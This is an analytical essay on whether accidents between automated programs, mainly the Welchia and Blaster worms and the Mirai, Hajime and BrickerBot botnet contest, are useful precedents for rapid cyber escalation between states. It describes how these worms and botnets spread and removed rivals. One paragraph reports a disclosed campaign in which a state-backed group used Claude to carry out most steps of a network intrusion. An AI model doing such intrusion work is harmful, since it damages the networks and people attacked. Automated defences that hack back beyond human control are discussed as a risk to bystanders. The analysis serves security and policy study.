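# Runaway interactions between automated programs as precedents for rapid cyber escalation between states

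## Why accidents between programs are compared to cyber escalation

Automated cyber defences are programs that detect an attack on a computer network and respond without waiting for a person. Several states are funding research on them. Since at least 2015, some writers on security have asked whether two such defences, belonging to rival states, could each treat the other's reaction as a fresh attack and turn a small incident into a large one before anyone in either government understood it.

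No publicly known conflict has escalated this way, so these writers argue from accidents elsewhere. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a textbook on fly genetics above $23.6 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour while automated traders bought and sold. How much we can learn about states from such events depends on exactly what happened, and most retellings give them only a sentence or two.

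### Intrusions, responses and escalation

In a network intrusion, someone enters computers without permission. The intruder usually surveys the network from outside, finds a flaw in its software, writes or obtains code that exploits the flaw, gets in, and then copies data out or does damage. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which a group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to carry out most of these steps. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human guidance, and that the work took a few days instead of the months skilled people would have needed.

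An automated response is an action that a defensive system takes without a person's approval when it detects an intrusion. Most such actions stay inside the defender's own network. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of choosing how to contain an intruder and changing the rules of a firewall, the filter that controls which traffic may pass. In an out-of-network response, the defender acts on machines it does not own, for instance by breaking into the computer from which the attack seems to come ("hacking back"). Hacking back gives the other side's defence something to detect, whereas cutting off one of the defender's own machines does nothing to anybody else's network.

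Governments have an official interest in faster responses. British, American and Canadian defence bodies formalised a joint research effort in 2024, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), which gives "fully-autonomous cyber defence" as the goal of this line of research. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". This goes further than defence, since disruption normally means acting on someone else's machines. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* reports that a US Army exercise with 14 technology companies ended in the view that defence at human speed may no longer be enough against attackers who use AI.

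A conflict between states escalates when it grows in intensity or scope, for example from spying to sabotage, from one network to many, or from cyberattacks to bombing. In flash escalation, automated actions and reactions drive this growth faster than people can assess and stop it. Some writers call this "flash war".

### Feedback loops, gain and tight coupling

In a feedback loop between programs, one program's output affects what another program does, and the other program's output then becomes input to the first. Diners in a crowded restaurant can form the same kind of loop. People at one table talk louder to hear each other over the next table, the people at that table do the same, and the first group then talks louder again.

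Whether a loop runs away depends on its gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. A familiar example is a microphone in front of the loudspeaker it feeds. Suppose each trip, from microphone to amplifier to loudspeaker and back through the air, multiplies a sound by 1.2. After ten trips the sound is about six times as strong, and after fifty it would be some 9,000 times as strong if the amplifier did not reach its limit first. Lowering the volume until the factor is 0.8 makes the same sound shrink to about a tenth of its strength in ten trips. A disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × *g*ⁿ after *n* trips if the gain *g* stays constant, though in practice it seldom does for long.

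If two automated defences hacked back at each other, the exchange would die out if each answered with a little less than it had received, and grow if each answered with a little more. A loop alone is therefore no reason for alarm, but a single setting in a configuration file could determine whether it escalates.

Tight coupling is a connection in which a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. Cars driving bumper to bumper are tightly coupled because when one driver brakes, those behind have no choice but to brake too. If the cars were a hundred metres apart, the drivers behind wouldn't notice the same touch on the brakes. Gain is how much a disturbance grows on each trip around a loop, while coupling concerns how long the trip takes and whether anyone can intervene during it. A loop with a gain of 1.2 multiplies a disturbance about sixfold in ten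 trips, which takes ten days if each trip takes a day and one second if each trip takes a tenth of a second.

### Loops, one-way reactions and lone failures

Writers who cite accidents between programs often run three different things together.

In a true loop, each side reacts to the other. The booksellers' programs are the clearest example, since each set its price based on the other's.

In a one-way reaction, a program responds to something and the response has harmful side effects, but the thing it responded to does not change in return. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on trading programs built on language models, recalls the automated news readers that sold shares on a false tweet from the Associated Press. The tweet stayed as it was, however much the programs sold. (Their selling could then start a loop among the sellers, but that would be a further link in the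 chain.)

A program can fail without interacting with another program. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko malfunctioned and reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the new system, doubted that a real attack would consist of five missiles, and did not pass the alert on.

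The three cases differ in whether one party would have carried on if the other's behaviour had been held fixed. If one bookseller had frozen its price, the other's would have stopped climbing too, so their pricing was a loop. The tweet was fixed from the start, and the programs sold anyway. Oko would have reported missiles whatever American computers were doing.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The owner of a faulty warning system can repair it, and a sceptical officer can catch the error in the meantime. The owner of a program that reacts badly to false news can switch it off. A loop is harder to deal with because it can arise between programs that each work as their designers intended, so testing only one of them will not reveal it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons that pass their tests individually could still produce a catastrophe when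 militaries deploy them together.

The same test applies to every case below: the Welchia worm of 2003, a self-copying program whose author meant it to remove another worm; the contest among Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot for the same poorly secured internet devices; the book price; the flash crash; and the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. Some of these events have more than one part, and a lone failure in one program can start a loop among others, so it is safer to apply the test to each link than to the event as a whole.

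### How the comparison entered the debate

Caton (2013) made an early version of this comparison in *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations*, presented at a 2013 conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see danger in an opponent's move. Caton took this as the rough upper limit of an "ultra-tactical" realm, in which programs act too fast for people to follow. At that speed, an automated response is a decision its designers made beforehand, based on a guess about what might happen. Caton therefore asked whether such a response could distinguish an enemy's attack from the odd behaviour that a complicated network produces by itself.

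Caton's example of such behaviour was the flash crash, in which trading algorithms that were "individually well designed" interacted to bring the market down. A few months before Caton wrote, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Caton suggested worrying less about that and more about a "cyber tsunami", a disaster with no attacker behind it. Caton added that tight coupling would make a centralised system of automated operations risky to run. In "Mixed Signals", one of the futures Caton sketched, automated defences are everywhere, military operations run over the public internet, and the effects of those operations are hard to separate from everything else.

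Caton was mainly concerned that a military's own automation might mislead or damage it, which is not yet the idea of two states provoking each other. Such harm could come from a one-way reaction or a single failure as easily as from a feedback loop.

The two-state version appeared in April 2015, as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Velez-Green (2015), then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* for Defense One. The essay presented three accidents together: the book price, the Soviet false alarm and the flash crash. Velez-Green thought the danger was "especially acute" in cyberspace, and imagined two countries whose defences hack back at each other until an isolated data theft becomes a "flash war".

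All three accidents are meant to show that a person should stay in the decision. The Soviet case supports this well, but it involved one system failing on its own, and Petrov had a single report to judge and enough time to doubt it. It offers little guidance on whether a person could interrupt two programs that are already responding to each other in fractions of a second. Velez-Green also acknowledged that the cyber scenario was hypothetical. Hacking back was technically feasible but very hard, and it was "neither current nor anticipated future U.S. policy".

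The phrase caught on, and Paul Scharre used "Flash War" as the title of one part of *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons. By 2025 the flash crash had become a common example, used to support quite different claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* asks readers to imagine automated retaliation with "missiles instead of stocks". *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites the crash in discussing automated nuclear systems. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, apply it to AI on the battlefield and propose automatic halts like those on stock exchanges. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it to illustrate nearly the opposite of a flash war, a gradual loss of human control, on the grounds that the collapse took minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years.

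Details have changed in the retelling. Caton, drawing on the official investigation, put the sudden fall at 5 to 6 percent within minutes. Brown, Gould and Hamilton put it at more than 9 percent in five minutes, which seems to include losses from earlier in the day.

In 2026 the example spread to commerce, when *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cited the crash in a warning about AI agents that shop for consumers. The term "flash wars" also appears in the literature on network defence, though not always in strong work. In their 2026 conference paper *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly use it for wars too fast for human oversight, but grant that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems is not a current capability. They declare ChatGPT as a drafting tool. Most of the later works concern weapons or markets. For two states' cyber defences, the comparison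 still relies heavily on what Caton and Velez-Green wrote more than a decade ago.

### What a precedent can establish

Researchers in this field commonly argue by analogy because there has been little fighting between states in cyberspace to study directly. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) presents 14 such analogies, including the railways of 1914 as a model of how a crisis can lead to pre-emptive attack.

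A past accident between programs proves that such accidents are possible. If two pricing programs each did what its owner wanted but together produced a price that neither owner wanted, then programs that work well alone will not necessarily work well together. Good documentation of an accident also shows what each program measured, how it responded, how long each round of responses took, and what ended the accident. Anyone can then compare each of these details with a cyber defence.

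Such an accident does not show how likely a runaway interaction is. Estimating that would require knowing how often similar programs interact without anything going wrong, and nobody keeps that count. Pricing programs constantly adjust to each other on online marketplaces, and the fly book became famous because its price was absurd. Even a good count for booksellers would not carry over to states, because how strongly a loop amplifies changes depends on the rules in the particular programs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that common vulnerabilities and shared infrastructure provide possible mechanisms for a wide cyber failure, but holds that their significance "must be established for the assessed deployment".

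Evidence from cyber operations is more relevant, but also inconclusive. One doubt is whether enough of the activity is fast. MalwareTech argues in a security blog post, *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), that "machine speed" describes a very small subset of attacks, and that the most harmful attacks tend to be only partly automated or not automated at all. If state operations follow that pattern, two automated defences would seldom interact at full speed. But the pattern may not last. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed was mostly automated, and Sabin reports in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (2026) that state-backed hackers are finding ways to work at remarkable speed and scale.

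The other evidence is the history of offensive cyber operations between rival states. Just Security notes that decades of these operations have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators were in charge and states could pause, redirect or abort them. This history is a better guide to state behaviour than any stock market, but people controlled those operations, and an automated response, by definition, goes ahead without a person's approval.

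## The Welchia worm's attempt to clean up after Blaster, 2003

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in a service that ran on almost every Windows computer and let a program on one machine request work from another. Ten days later a working attack on the flaw was public, and on 11 August somebody released Blaster, a worm that used it. In the first hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, and it passed 100,000 within a week. Many infected machines kept restarting. Blaster also carried instructions to flood Microsoft's update website, where people would go for the patch.

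On 15 August a member of the Full Disclosure security mailing list suggested answering Blaster with a second worm that would enter computers through the same flaw, remove Blaster, install the patch and spread to other machines. Schmehl (2003), a security officer at a Texas university, replied sarcastically that users would then have to learn that some worms are bad and others good. Three days later such a worm was spreading. Symantec, an antivirus company, called it Welchia, and Microsoft called it Nachi.

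### How Welchia worked

Peter Ferrie, Frédéric Perriot and Péter Ször of Symantec analyzed the worm in the October 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin. Welchia installed itself as a background service that started with the computer. It stopped any running program named "msblast" and deleted the file of that name. It then checked the machine's language settings, and on some machines it downloaded Microsoft's patch, installed it and restarted the computer.

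Welchia then looked for more machines to infect. It first checked for an internet connection by looking up microsoft.com, and if that failed, it waited ten minutes and tried again. It then went through the 65,536 addresses around its own, three nearby blocks of the same size, one block from a built-in list of 76 networks (most of them Chinese), and finally 65,536 random addresses. It sent pings, short messages that prompt a reply, and attacked the machines that answered. It could enter through the flaw Blaster used or through a second one in Microsoft's web server software. At the end of each round, it checked again for Blaster and started over.

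Welchia also checked the date each time it started and deleted itself if the year was 2004. An infected machine that nobody restarted would therefore keep attacking others into the new year.

The patching failed in several ways. Welchia fetched the patch only for machines set to US English or to the languages of China, Taiwan, Japan and Korea, so it removed Blaster from a French or German machine but left the vulnerability open. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the machine open to the same attack and cause problems when its owner tried to install the real patch. The worm's version was also missing from Windows' list of installed programs, so an administrator who checked there would not have seen it. Welchia did nothing about the web server flaw. Its removal of Blaster was also limited, because it recognised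 Blaster by name and would have left a variant with a different file name in place.

Some people called Welchia a "good worm". Ferrie, Perriot and Ször preferred "jealous worm", because closing the first flaw hurt Blaster more than it hurt Welchia, which had a second way in. Weaver and Ellis (2006) wrote in *White Worms Don't Work* that Welchia opened a backdoor on the machines it entered and patched them to keep competitors out. But the Virus Bulletin analysis lists no payload beyond the removal and the patching, and someone who wanted to keep control of the machines is unlikely to have programmed the worm to delete itself within five months. Whatever the author intended, Welchia caused damage by the way it searched for new machines.

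### The Navy Marine Corps Intranet

The best-documented victim was a network that the US Navy was building for its shore bases and the Marine Corps. The contractor Electronic Data Systems (EDS) ran it. By August 2003, EDS had moved 96,815 of about 400,000 planned users onto it, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm*.

Blaster had not infected the Navy's network. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* explains that the Navy had updated its antivirus software to recognise Blaster, but was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. It planned to install the patch in the week of 18 August. Welchia struck at 3:05 p.m. that Monday, when the hole was still open and the antivirus software did not yet recognise the new worm. By the time Symantec released an update that night, thousands of machines were infected.

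According to EDS, the worm's pings used up huge amounts of bandwidth inside the network (French, 2003, *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet*). This slowed the repair, because EDS had to send Symantec's fix to users over the same clogged connections.

Accounts of the damage differ widely. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list on 21 August that three quarters of the network had reportedly been unusable. Route Fifty reported that web services came to a near standstill on 50,000 PCs, a little over half the number of users. EDS denied to IT World Canada that the network had ever been "down or broken". It admitted only to intermittent delays in e-mail and access to some shared drives, and said individual desktops still worked. The Navy said that earlier statements about the network going off-line were inaccurate, and that the worm had reached only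 the unclassified part.

These accounts are mostly compatible. By EDS's standard, a PC that opens documents is working, even if its user cannot send e-mail or load a web page and finds it close to useless. The figure of three quarters is the least reliable, since Weaver was repeating a news report. EDS had reasons to play down the incident, as it had recently called the network the most secure in government and could earn up to $10 million a year if the network did well in security tests.

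The recovery is less disputed. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* reported that the worm still affected about 5,000 computers on the morning of 21 August, and that EDS and the Navy had to send people to small, remote sites where some of them were located. By 22 August the network was about 95 percent operational.

Donelan (2003), writing to a mailing list of network operators, guessed that this network suffered so badly because EDS had put some 100,000 identically configured machines on it without internal barriers, so anything that could enter one machine could enter them all. Donelan admitted to not knowing how the network worked, but the guess fits the worm's habit of searching the addresses nearest to it first.

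### Other victims, and how long the worms lasted

Blaster had tried perhaps one address per second. A machine with Welchia could try up to 300 times as many, according to DePaul Information Services' *Recovering from the W32.Blaster/W32.Nachi Worm*. The university cut off any computer that had either worm. On Abilene, a backbone network for American research universities, ping replies rose sharply. Pearson (2003), who ran a security centre for those universities, attributed at least some of the rise to Welchia. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* describes a mechanism separate from the search for new machines, in which many PCs on one company's network downloaded the patch at the same moment and brought the network down.

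Blaster's outbreak had faded before Welchia appeared. The number of machines seen scanning for victims began to fall within eight hours of Blaster's release. It halved roughly every twelve hours for about four days, as people patched or unplugged their machines and network operators blocked the traffic, and then levelled off. Scanning for the same flaw rose again when Welchia arrived on 18 August. Paxson (2005) noted in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* that most infections commonly attributed to Blaster were really Welchia.

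People did little to remove Welchia. Van Dussen (2004), a network operator who had tracked the worm since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that only 20 to 30 percent of infected machines had been cleaned by January, when the rest began to restart and the worm deleted itself. Welchia had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows at the internet provider where Lewinski (2004) worked, but by mid-January pings there were back to their old level. Both are estimates from single vantage points, but they agree on the timing, which fits the worm's date check.

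Blaster outlasted Welchia, the worm written to remove it. In August and September 2004, more than 200,000 addresses were still sending Blaster's probes into a single block of unused internet addresses, and in 2005 Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Similarly, in 2001 the worm Code Red 2 killed off the original Code Red, but Paxson's measurements show the original coming back after Code Red 2 reached its programmed end.

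### A model of two worms

A short calculation shows why a cleaner of this kind does not make a network quieter. Let *S* be the share of vulnerable machines that neither worm has reached, *I* the share with Blaster and *W* the share with the cleaner, so that *S* + *I* + *W* = 1. Both worms spread at rate *b*, and the cleaner takes over Blaster's machines at rate *c*:

d*I*/d*t* = *bSI* − *cIW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bSW* + *cIW*

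Every machine that Blaster loses goes to the cleaner, so *cIW* appears in both lines with opposite signs. Adding the lines cancels it:

d(*I* + *W*)/d*t* = *bS*(*I* + *W*)

This is the equation for one worm spreading alone, so the number of machines scanning for victims rises as it would have without a cleaning worm, whichever worm prevails.

The rate *c* affects only which worm holds the machines. The equations imply that the ratio *W*/*I* grows at the rate *c*(*I* + *W*), so a cleaner that can take over Blaster's machines at all will eventually have nearly all of them. Suppose that *b* and *c* are both 1 per hour, that Blaster starts with 10 percent of the machines and that the cleaner starts with 0.1 percent:

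| Hours | Blaster | Cleaner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 81% | 5% | 86% |
| 7 | 47% | 52% | 99% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | nearly 100% |

By the tenth hour the cleaner has all but eliminated Blaster, and almost every vulnerable machine is scanning the network. The model counts machines, not messages, so the traffic could be far worse than with Blaster alone. If each copy of the cleaner sent 300 times as many probes as a copy of Blaster, which is DePaul's upper figure, traffic at hour ten would be nearly 290 times what Blaster would have produced on the same machines.

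The model assumes that any machine can reach any other equally easily, that congestion slows nothing down, that both worms use the same flaw and spread equally fast, and that the cleaner never stops. It also leaves out the people who had patched or disconnected many machines before Welchia arrived in 2003. Welchia itself had a second way into machines and searched much faster than Blaster. For these reasons, the real numbers were very different from those in the table. The model's main result is that a cleaner that keeps scanning from every machine it cleans cannot reduce the number of machines scanning. This result does not depend on the particular rates, and the rise in scanning after 18 August is consistent with it.

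Published models differ mainly in what they assume about *c*. Weaver and Ellis simulated 300,000 vulnerable machines. Once the original worm had infected 0.01 percent of them (30 machines), they released a cleaner that spread equally fast. In the median run, the cleaner saved less than 3 percent of the total. The equations above give almost the same answer if *c* is zero, meaning that the cleaner can protect uninfected machines but cannot take over infected ones. The original worm then continues to outnumber the cleaner 30 to 1, and the cleaner ends up with one machine in 31, or about 3.2 percent. If both start together, each gets half, as Weaver and Ellis also report.

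Cleaners do better in Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*. Their equations have the same form as those above, with a separate rate for each worm and extra terms for machines that people patch or clean by hand. Their cleaner can take over infected machines, as Welchia did. When they simulated 1,000 machines and released two equally fast worms together, the malicious one still reached up to 35 percent of the machines at some point. (The simple equations give 1 − ln 2, or about 31 percent.) A cleaner that scanned twice as fast held it to 2 percent. To keep the malicious worm below half of the machines, an equally fast cleaner had to start within half a second, whereas Welchia started a week after Blaster. The half second is not an estimate for the internet, because every address the simulated worms tried belonged to a vulnerable machine,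 so the outbreak was over in seconds.

A defensive worm could stop a malicious one and still overload the network. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* evaluates defences by the bandwidth they use and the peak rate of scanning, as well as by the number of machines they protect.

### The argument over defensive worms

The idea of a helpful worm predated Welchia. On the day Welchia appeared, Meltzer (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called it one of "a growing group" and predicted that it would set off the usual debate. Meltzer's reading list included the Cheese worm and Code Green, both from 2001, and recent articles for and against such worms.

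Supporters argued that a worm could patch machines quickly and cheaply, including those whose owners never would, and so protect everybody else. The aftermath of Blaster gives this argument some force. Microsoft had released its patch almost four weeks before Blaster appeared, and many machines still lacked it a year later. Some researchers also thought that people reacted too slowly. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method for turning a malicious worm into an "anti-worm" that disinfects the machines the original has reached, and tested it in simulations on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, a worm from January 2003.

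Welchia bore out most of the opponents' objections. During the Slammer outbreak, Miller (2003) had pointed out that a single bug can turn a mostly harmless worm into a crippling one, and that "nobody has a spare Internet" to test it on. On 18 August Weaver called such worms blatantly illegal and said they come too late, because somebody has to write and test the cleaner while the first worm is already spreading. A competent attacker, he added, will have the first worm close the hole it used anyway. Three days later, after the news from the Navy, Weaver called the episode "the final nail in the coffin". In a 2005 review of defences, Paxson said that creating anti-worms automatically is as crazy as it sounds.

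Weaver and Ellis brought these objections together in 2006 and added two that matter more for states. First, the best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day, so a system that launched a ready-made cleaner at each alarm could cause a disaster when there was no attack. Second, worms spread across borders. A cleaner that one government had authorised could damage computers in another country, which might see this as an act of war and retaliate.

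Their alternative was ordinary patch management, in which an organisation installs software on its own machines to accept updates from a central server. It reaches only those machines, needs no scanning, and can be faster than any worm. But it does nothing for machines whose owners never install it, and those machines kept Blaster circulating.

There are also positions in between. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests limiting active methods to networks that a single company or agency owns. Provos (2004), in *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, set up decoy machines that immunised only the infected computers that contacted them. Such a decoy avoids the worst of Welchia's traffic, because it never goes looking for machines, but it still alters computers that may belong to somebody else. (Governments later carried out cleanups of private machines with a court's permission.)

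### A reaction in one direction

Blaster never reacted to Welchia. Blaster's author had finished it a week earlier, and it could not detect other worms. Any copy of Blaster that Welchia had not yet deleted kept scanning as before.

Neither worm scanned harder in response to the other, though the equations can suggest otherwise. *I* and *W* each appear in the other's equation because one worm was taking machines from the other. Each worm spread because every copy made further copies, which would have happened with either worm alone. The clearest example is the Navy's network, which Blaster had not entered. Welchia found almost nothing there to clean up but still clogged the network.

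Welchia is a precedent for automated cyber defence harming bystanders. It was in effect an out-of-network response, and it spread faster than anyone could correct its mistakes. The damage spread without any opponent striking back. If the Navy had blamed a foreign government and retaliated, that would have been escalation, but people would have made that decision, and they would have had days to investigate.

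A loop would have required someone to reprogram one worm in response to the other, and someone else to respond in turn, somewhat as the makers of Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot later competed for the same devices. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported on 12 February that Welchia's next version, Welchia.B, was removing a different worm, Mydoom.A, which was due to stop spreading that same day.

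## Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot compete for the same devices

In 2016 many home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders still used their factory passwords, which were often the same for every unit of a model. The devices ran day and night, their owners seldom updated them, and a hacked camera kept showing its picture. A program that tried random internet addresses and a short list of passwords could therefore take over hundreds of thousands of devices.

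Devices collected in this way form a botnet, a set of compromised machines under common control. Its operator can rent it out for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A cheap camera on a home connection can send only a limited amount of traffic, so an operator wants sole control of it. The devices became a shared resource that anyone could take over, and each newcomer could shut the others out.

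### Mirai removed its rivals

Mirai started spreading on 1 August 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its first seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They recorded the traffic reaching 4.7 million internet addresses that they used only for listening, and recognised Mirai by a quirk in the messages it sent when searching for devices to infect. They also set up decoy devices, gathered 1,028 samples of the program, and connected a simulated infected device to the operators' control servers to record the attack orders.

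Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The number doubled roughly every 75 minutes, compared with every nine minutes for Blaster. The total stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, reached 600,000 at the end of November after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. A few internet providers accounted for much of the decline. Telefónica Colombia, for example, lost 98.5 percent of its infections, which suggests that the provider intervened.

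On a newly infected device, Mirai shut down the remote-login service it had come in through, so that other programs could not get in the same way. It also stopped any rivals it found running, including other versions of Mirai and an older program called Qbot. But restarting the device removed Mirai and restored the login service, leaving the device open to whichever program found it first.

Mirai gained the ability to remove rivals after its launch. Antonakakis and colleagues found this ability in a sample from 29 September, about eight weeks later. The next day Mirai's creators published the source code, and other people began to run their own versions. By February the researchers could distinguish 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which suggests many separate operators. Dale Drew, chief security officer at the network company Level 3, was already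 speaking of a "turf war" in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*.

Some operators also attacked each other directly. Mirai botnets launched DDoS attacks on 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that Antonakakis and colleagues watched. But most attacks had other targets. In September one hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, and in October a series of attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

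### Hajime occupied devices without using them

Hajime appeared around the same time as Mirai and targeted many of the same devices. Like Mirai, it blocked the usual ways into a device after infecting it. But it had not launched any attacks by 2019, when Herwig, Harvey and colleagues published the most detailed study of it, *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. Hajime's author claimed to be a well-meaning hacker who was securing the devices, which would make it a self-appointed cleaner like Welchia before it.

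Hajime has no central control server. Its copies find each other and pass on updates through a public file-sharing network, which allowed Herwig and colleagues to count them. Every 16 minutes for four months in 2018, the researchers asked the network for the full list of devices offering Hajime's files. They then contacted each device and recorded its identifying key. Keys are better for counting than internet addresses because several devices can share an address and many providers change their customers' addresses often.

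At first the researchers saw about 40,000 infected devices at a time. On 24 March 2018, Hajime's developer released an update that exploited a flaw in MikroTik routers. An average of 71,000 devices were active in the first hour of the next day, and more than 93,000 a day later. Another update in May brought the number to almost 96,000. Most of the increase in March apparently came from routers that Hajime had previously been unable to infect, rather than from devices taken from Mirai.

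Over the four months, Herwig and colleagues recorded more than 10 million different keys. The number of infected devices was smaller, because a device received a new key whenever it restarted and Hajime infected it again, and some updates also changed the keys. Half of the keys lasted less than about five hours, so Hajime usually controlled a device, and protected it from other malware, only briefly.

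The author could also have changed Hajime's purpose at any time. Most copies checked for updates once a day, at midnight, and updates to the main program reached nearly all of them very quickly. Herwig and colleagues warned that the update mechanism could also deliver a large, coordinated attack. Owners of infected cameras had no control over this and depended on an anonymous person's continued good intentions.

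### How often devices changed hands

By early 2018, at least 39 variants of Mirai were in circulation. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked them with 7,500 decoys in eight networks. A weakness in how Mirai generated random numbers let Griffioen use the addresses a device tried to contact to calculate when its infection had begun. Griffioen could then distinguish successive infections of one device and see which variant had replaced which.

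About 27,000 devices became infected each day and about as many dropped out. Griffioen estimated that each infection led on average to 1.0033 new ones, a reproduction number so close to 1 that the botnets could barely maintain themselves. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, a paper by Griffioen from the same research, concludes that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept starting new infections from their own servers. The reproduction number describes programs copying themselves rather than provoking each other, although it resembles the gain of a feedback loop.

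Nearly all the vulnerable devices were already infected. Of the new infections, 88.5 percent were on devices that one of the botnets had controlled before, and Griffioen calls the contest largely a zero-sum game. But only 28,000 devices, or about 14 percent, passed from one variant to another at least once, while some 175,000 had only one variant throughout the study.

The reason is that a botnet usually got its own devices back. After a restart, devices stayed clean for 33 hours on average, but for only 1.5 hours when the same variant reinfected them. Mirai's devices sent every working password to a central server, so its operators had a list of devices to reinfect. Griffioen suspects that some operators also monitored which devices had stopped reporting and reinfected those before a rival could, but could not confirm this from outside the botnets.

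Eviction did not always work either. Griffioen found two or more variants running side by side on 8.9 percent of infected devices. The original Mirai searched for a second, less common way into devices but did not close it after entering, and most people who copied the code copied this mistake. It seems to have been corrected in two variants, Masuta and Sora, because Griffioen never found a rival on a device running either one.

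The malware probably caused some of the restarts. On one provider's network, devices infected with Masuta ran for an average of 32 minutes before restarting, and those infected with Miori, another Mirai variant, ran for 106 minutes. Hajime infections lasted far longer on the same network. A program that crashes its host also removes itself, so the next program may be able to take over the device without removing anything.

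### BrickerBot and its author's claims

BrickerBot, which became known in 2017, "bricked" the same kind of device instead of keeping control of it, damaging its software so badly that it no longer worked. Its creator, who used the name "the Janitor", presented this as a public service, arguing that many of these devices could never be made secure and that a disabled camera was better than one that took part in attacks.

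The Janitor later claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, a number nobody has verified. It is over sixteen times the number Mirai held at its peak, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Janitor's figure is a running total and Mirai's is a count at a single moment. The Janitor also took credit for outages in 2017 at internet providers in California and India, where customers' modems had stopped working. The outages happened, but nobody can tell from a broken modem alone who broke it, so the connection to BrickerBot depends largely on the Janitor's word.

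Krebs (2018) discussed the claims with Allison Nixon, director of security research at the company Flashpoint, who had no evidence that BrickerBot had spread widely. The people Nixon knew who ran decoy devices had never seen it, and Nixon thought some of them should have, given how many kinds of decoy were in use. However, the security company Radware had reported in April 2017 that BrickerBot had attacked its decoys. This shows that the program was active, but not how many devices it destroyed.

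In a comment below the interview, a reader calling himself DrCry objected that BrickerBot relied on sensors and struck back only at devices that had tried to break into one of them, so a decoy that merely waited for connections would never have encountered it. Another reader dismissed this as "technobabble" and pointed out that some decoys are real, vulnerable devices. DrCry's argument still has some merit, because Antonakakis and colleagues blocked their decoys from attacking anything, to avoid harming other people, so even a decoy infected by Mirai could not have set off such a sensor. But his comment is anonymous and does not fit well with Radware's observation.

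Nixon also thought BrickerBot could make matters worse. It often only restarted a device, Nixon said. Many devices at the time carried a copy of the first Mirai whose control server no longer existed, so the copy could not receive commands but still kept other malware out. Restarting such a device removed the old infection and let a working botnet in.

Krebs mentions that the Janitor also took credit for foiling Mirai's November 2016 attack on the routers of Deutsche Telekom, a German provider. Measured infections did fall after the attack, but Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation is that Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers.

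### What the programs did and what their authors did

Mirai evicted its rivals, Hajime locked Mirai out, and BrickerBot destroyed the devices they were competing for. The programs themselves did not move from one of these stages to the next, although the contest looks like escalation when told as a sequence.

A copy of Mirai removed the same list of rivals from every device it entered. It would have removed Qbot whether or not Qbot could remove Mirai, and losing a thousand devices to a rival did not make it more aggressive. Each takeover also usually closed the device to other malware, so the exchange stopped there until the device restarted. If Griffioen is right that some operators' servers detected lost devices and quickly reinfected them, those servers did react automatically to losses, but they only restored what the botnet had held before, so the loop did not grow.

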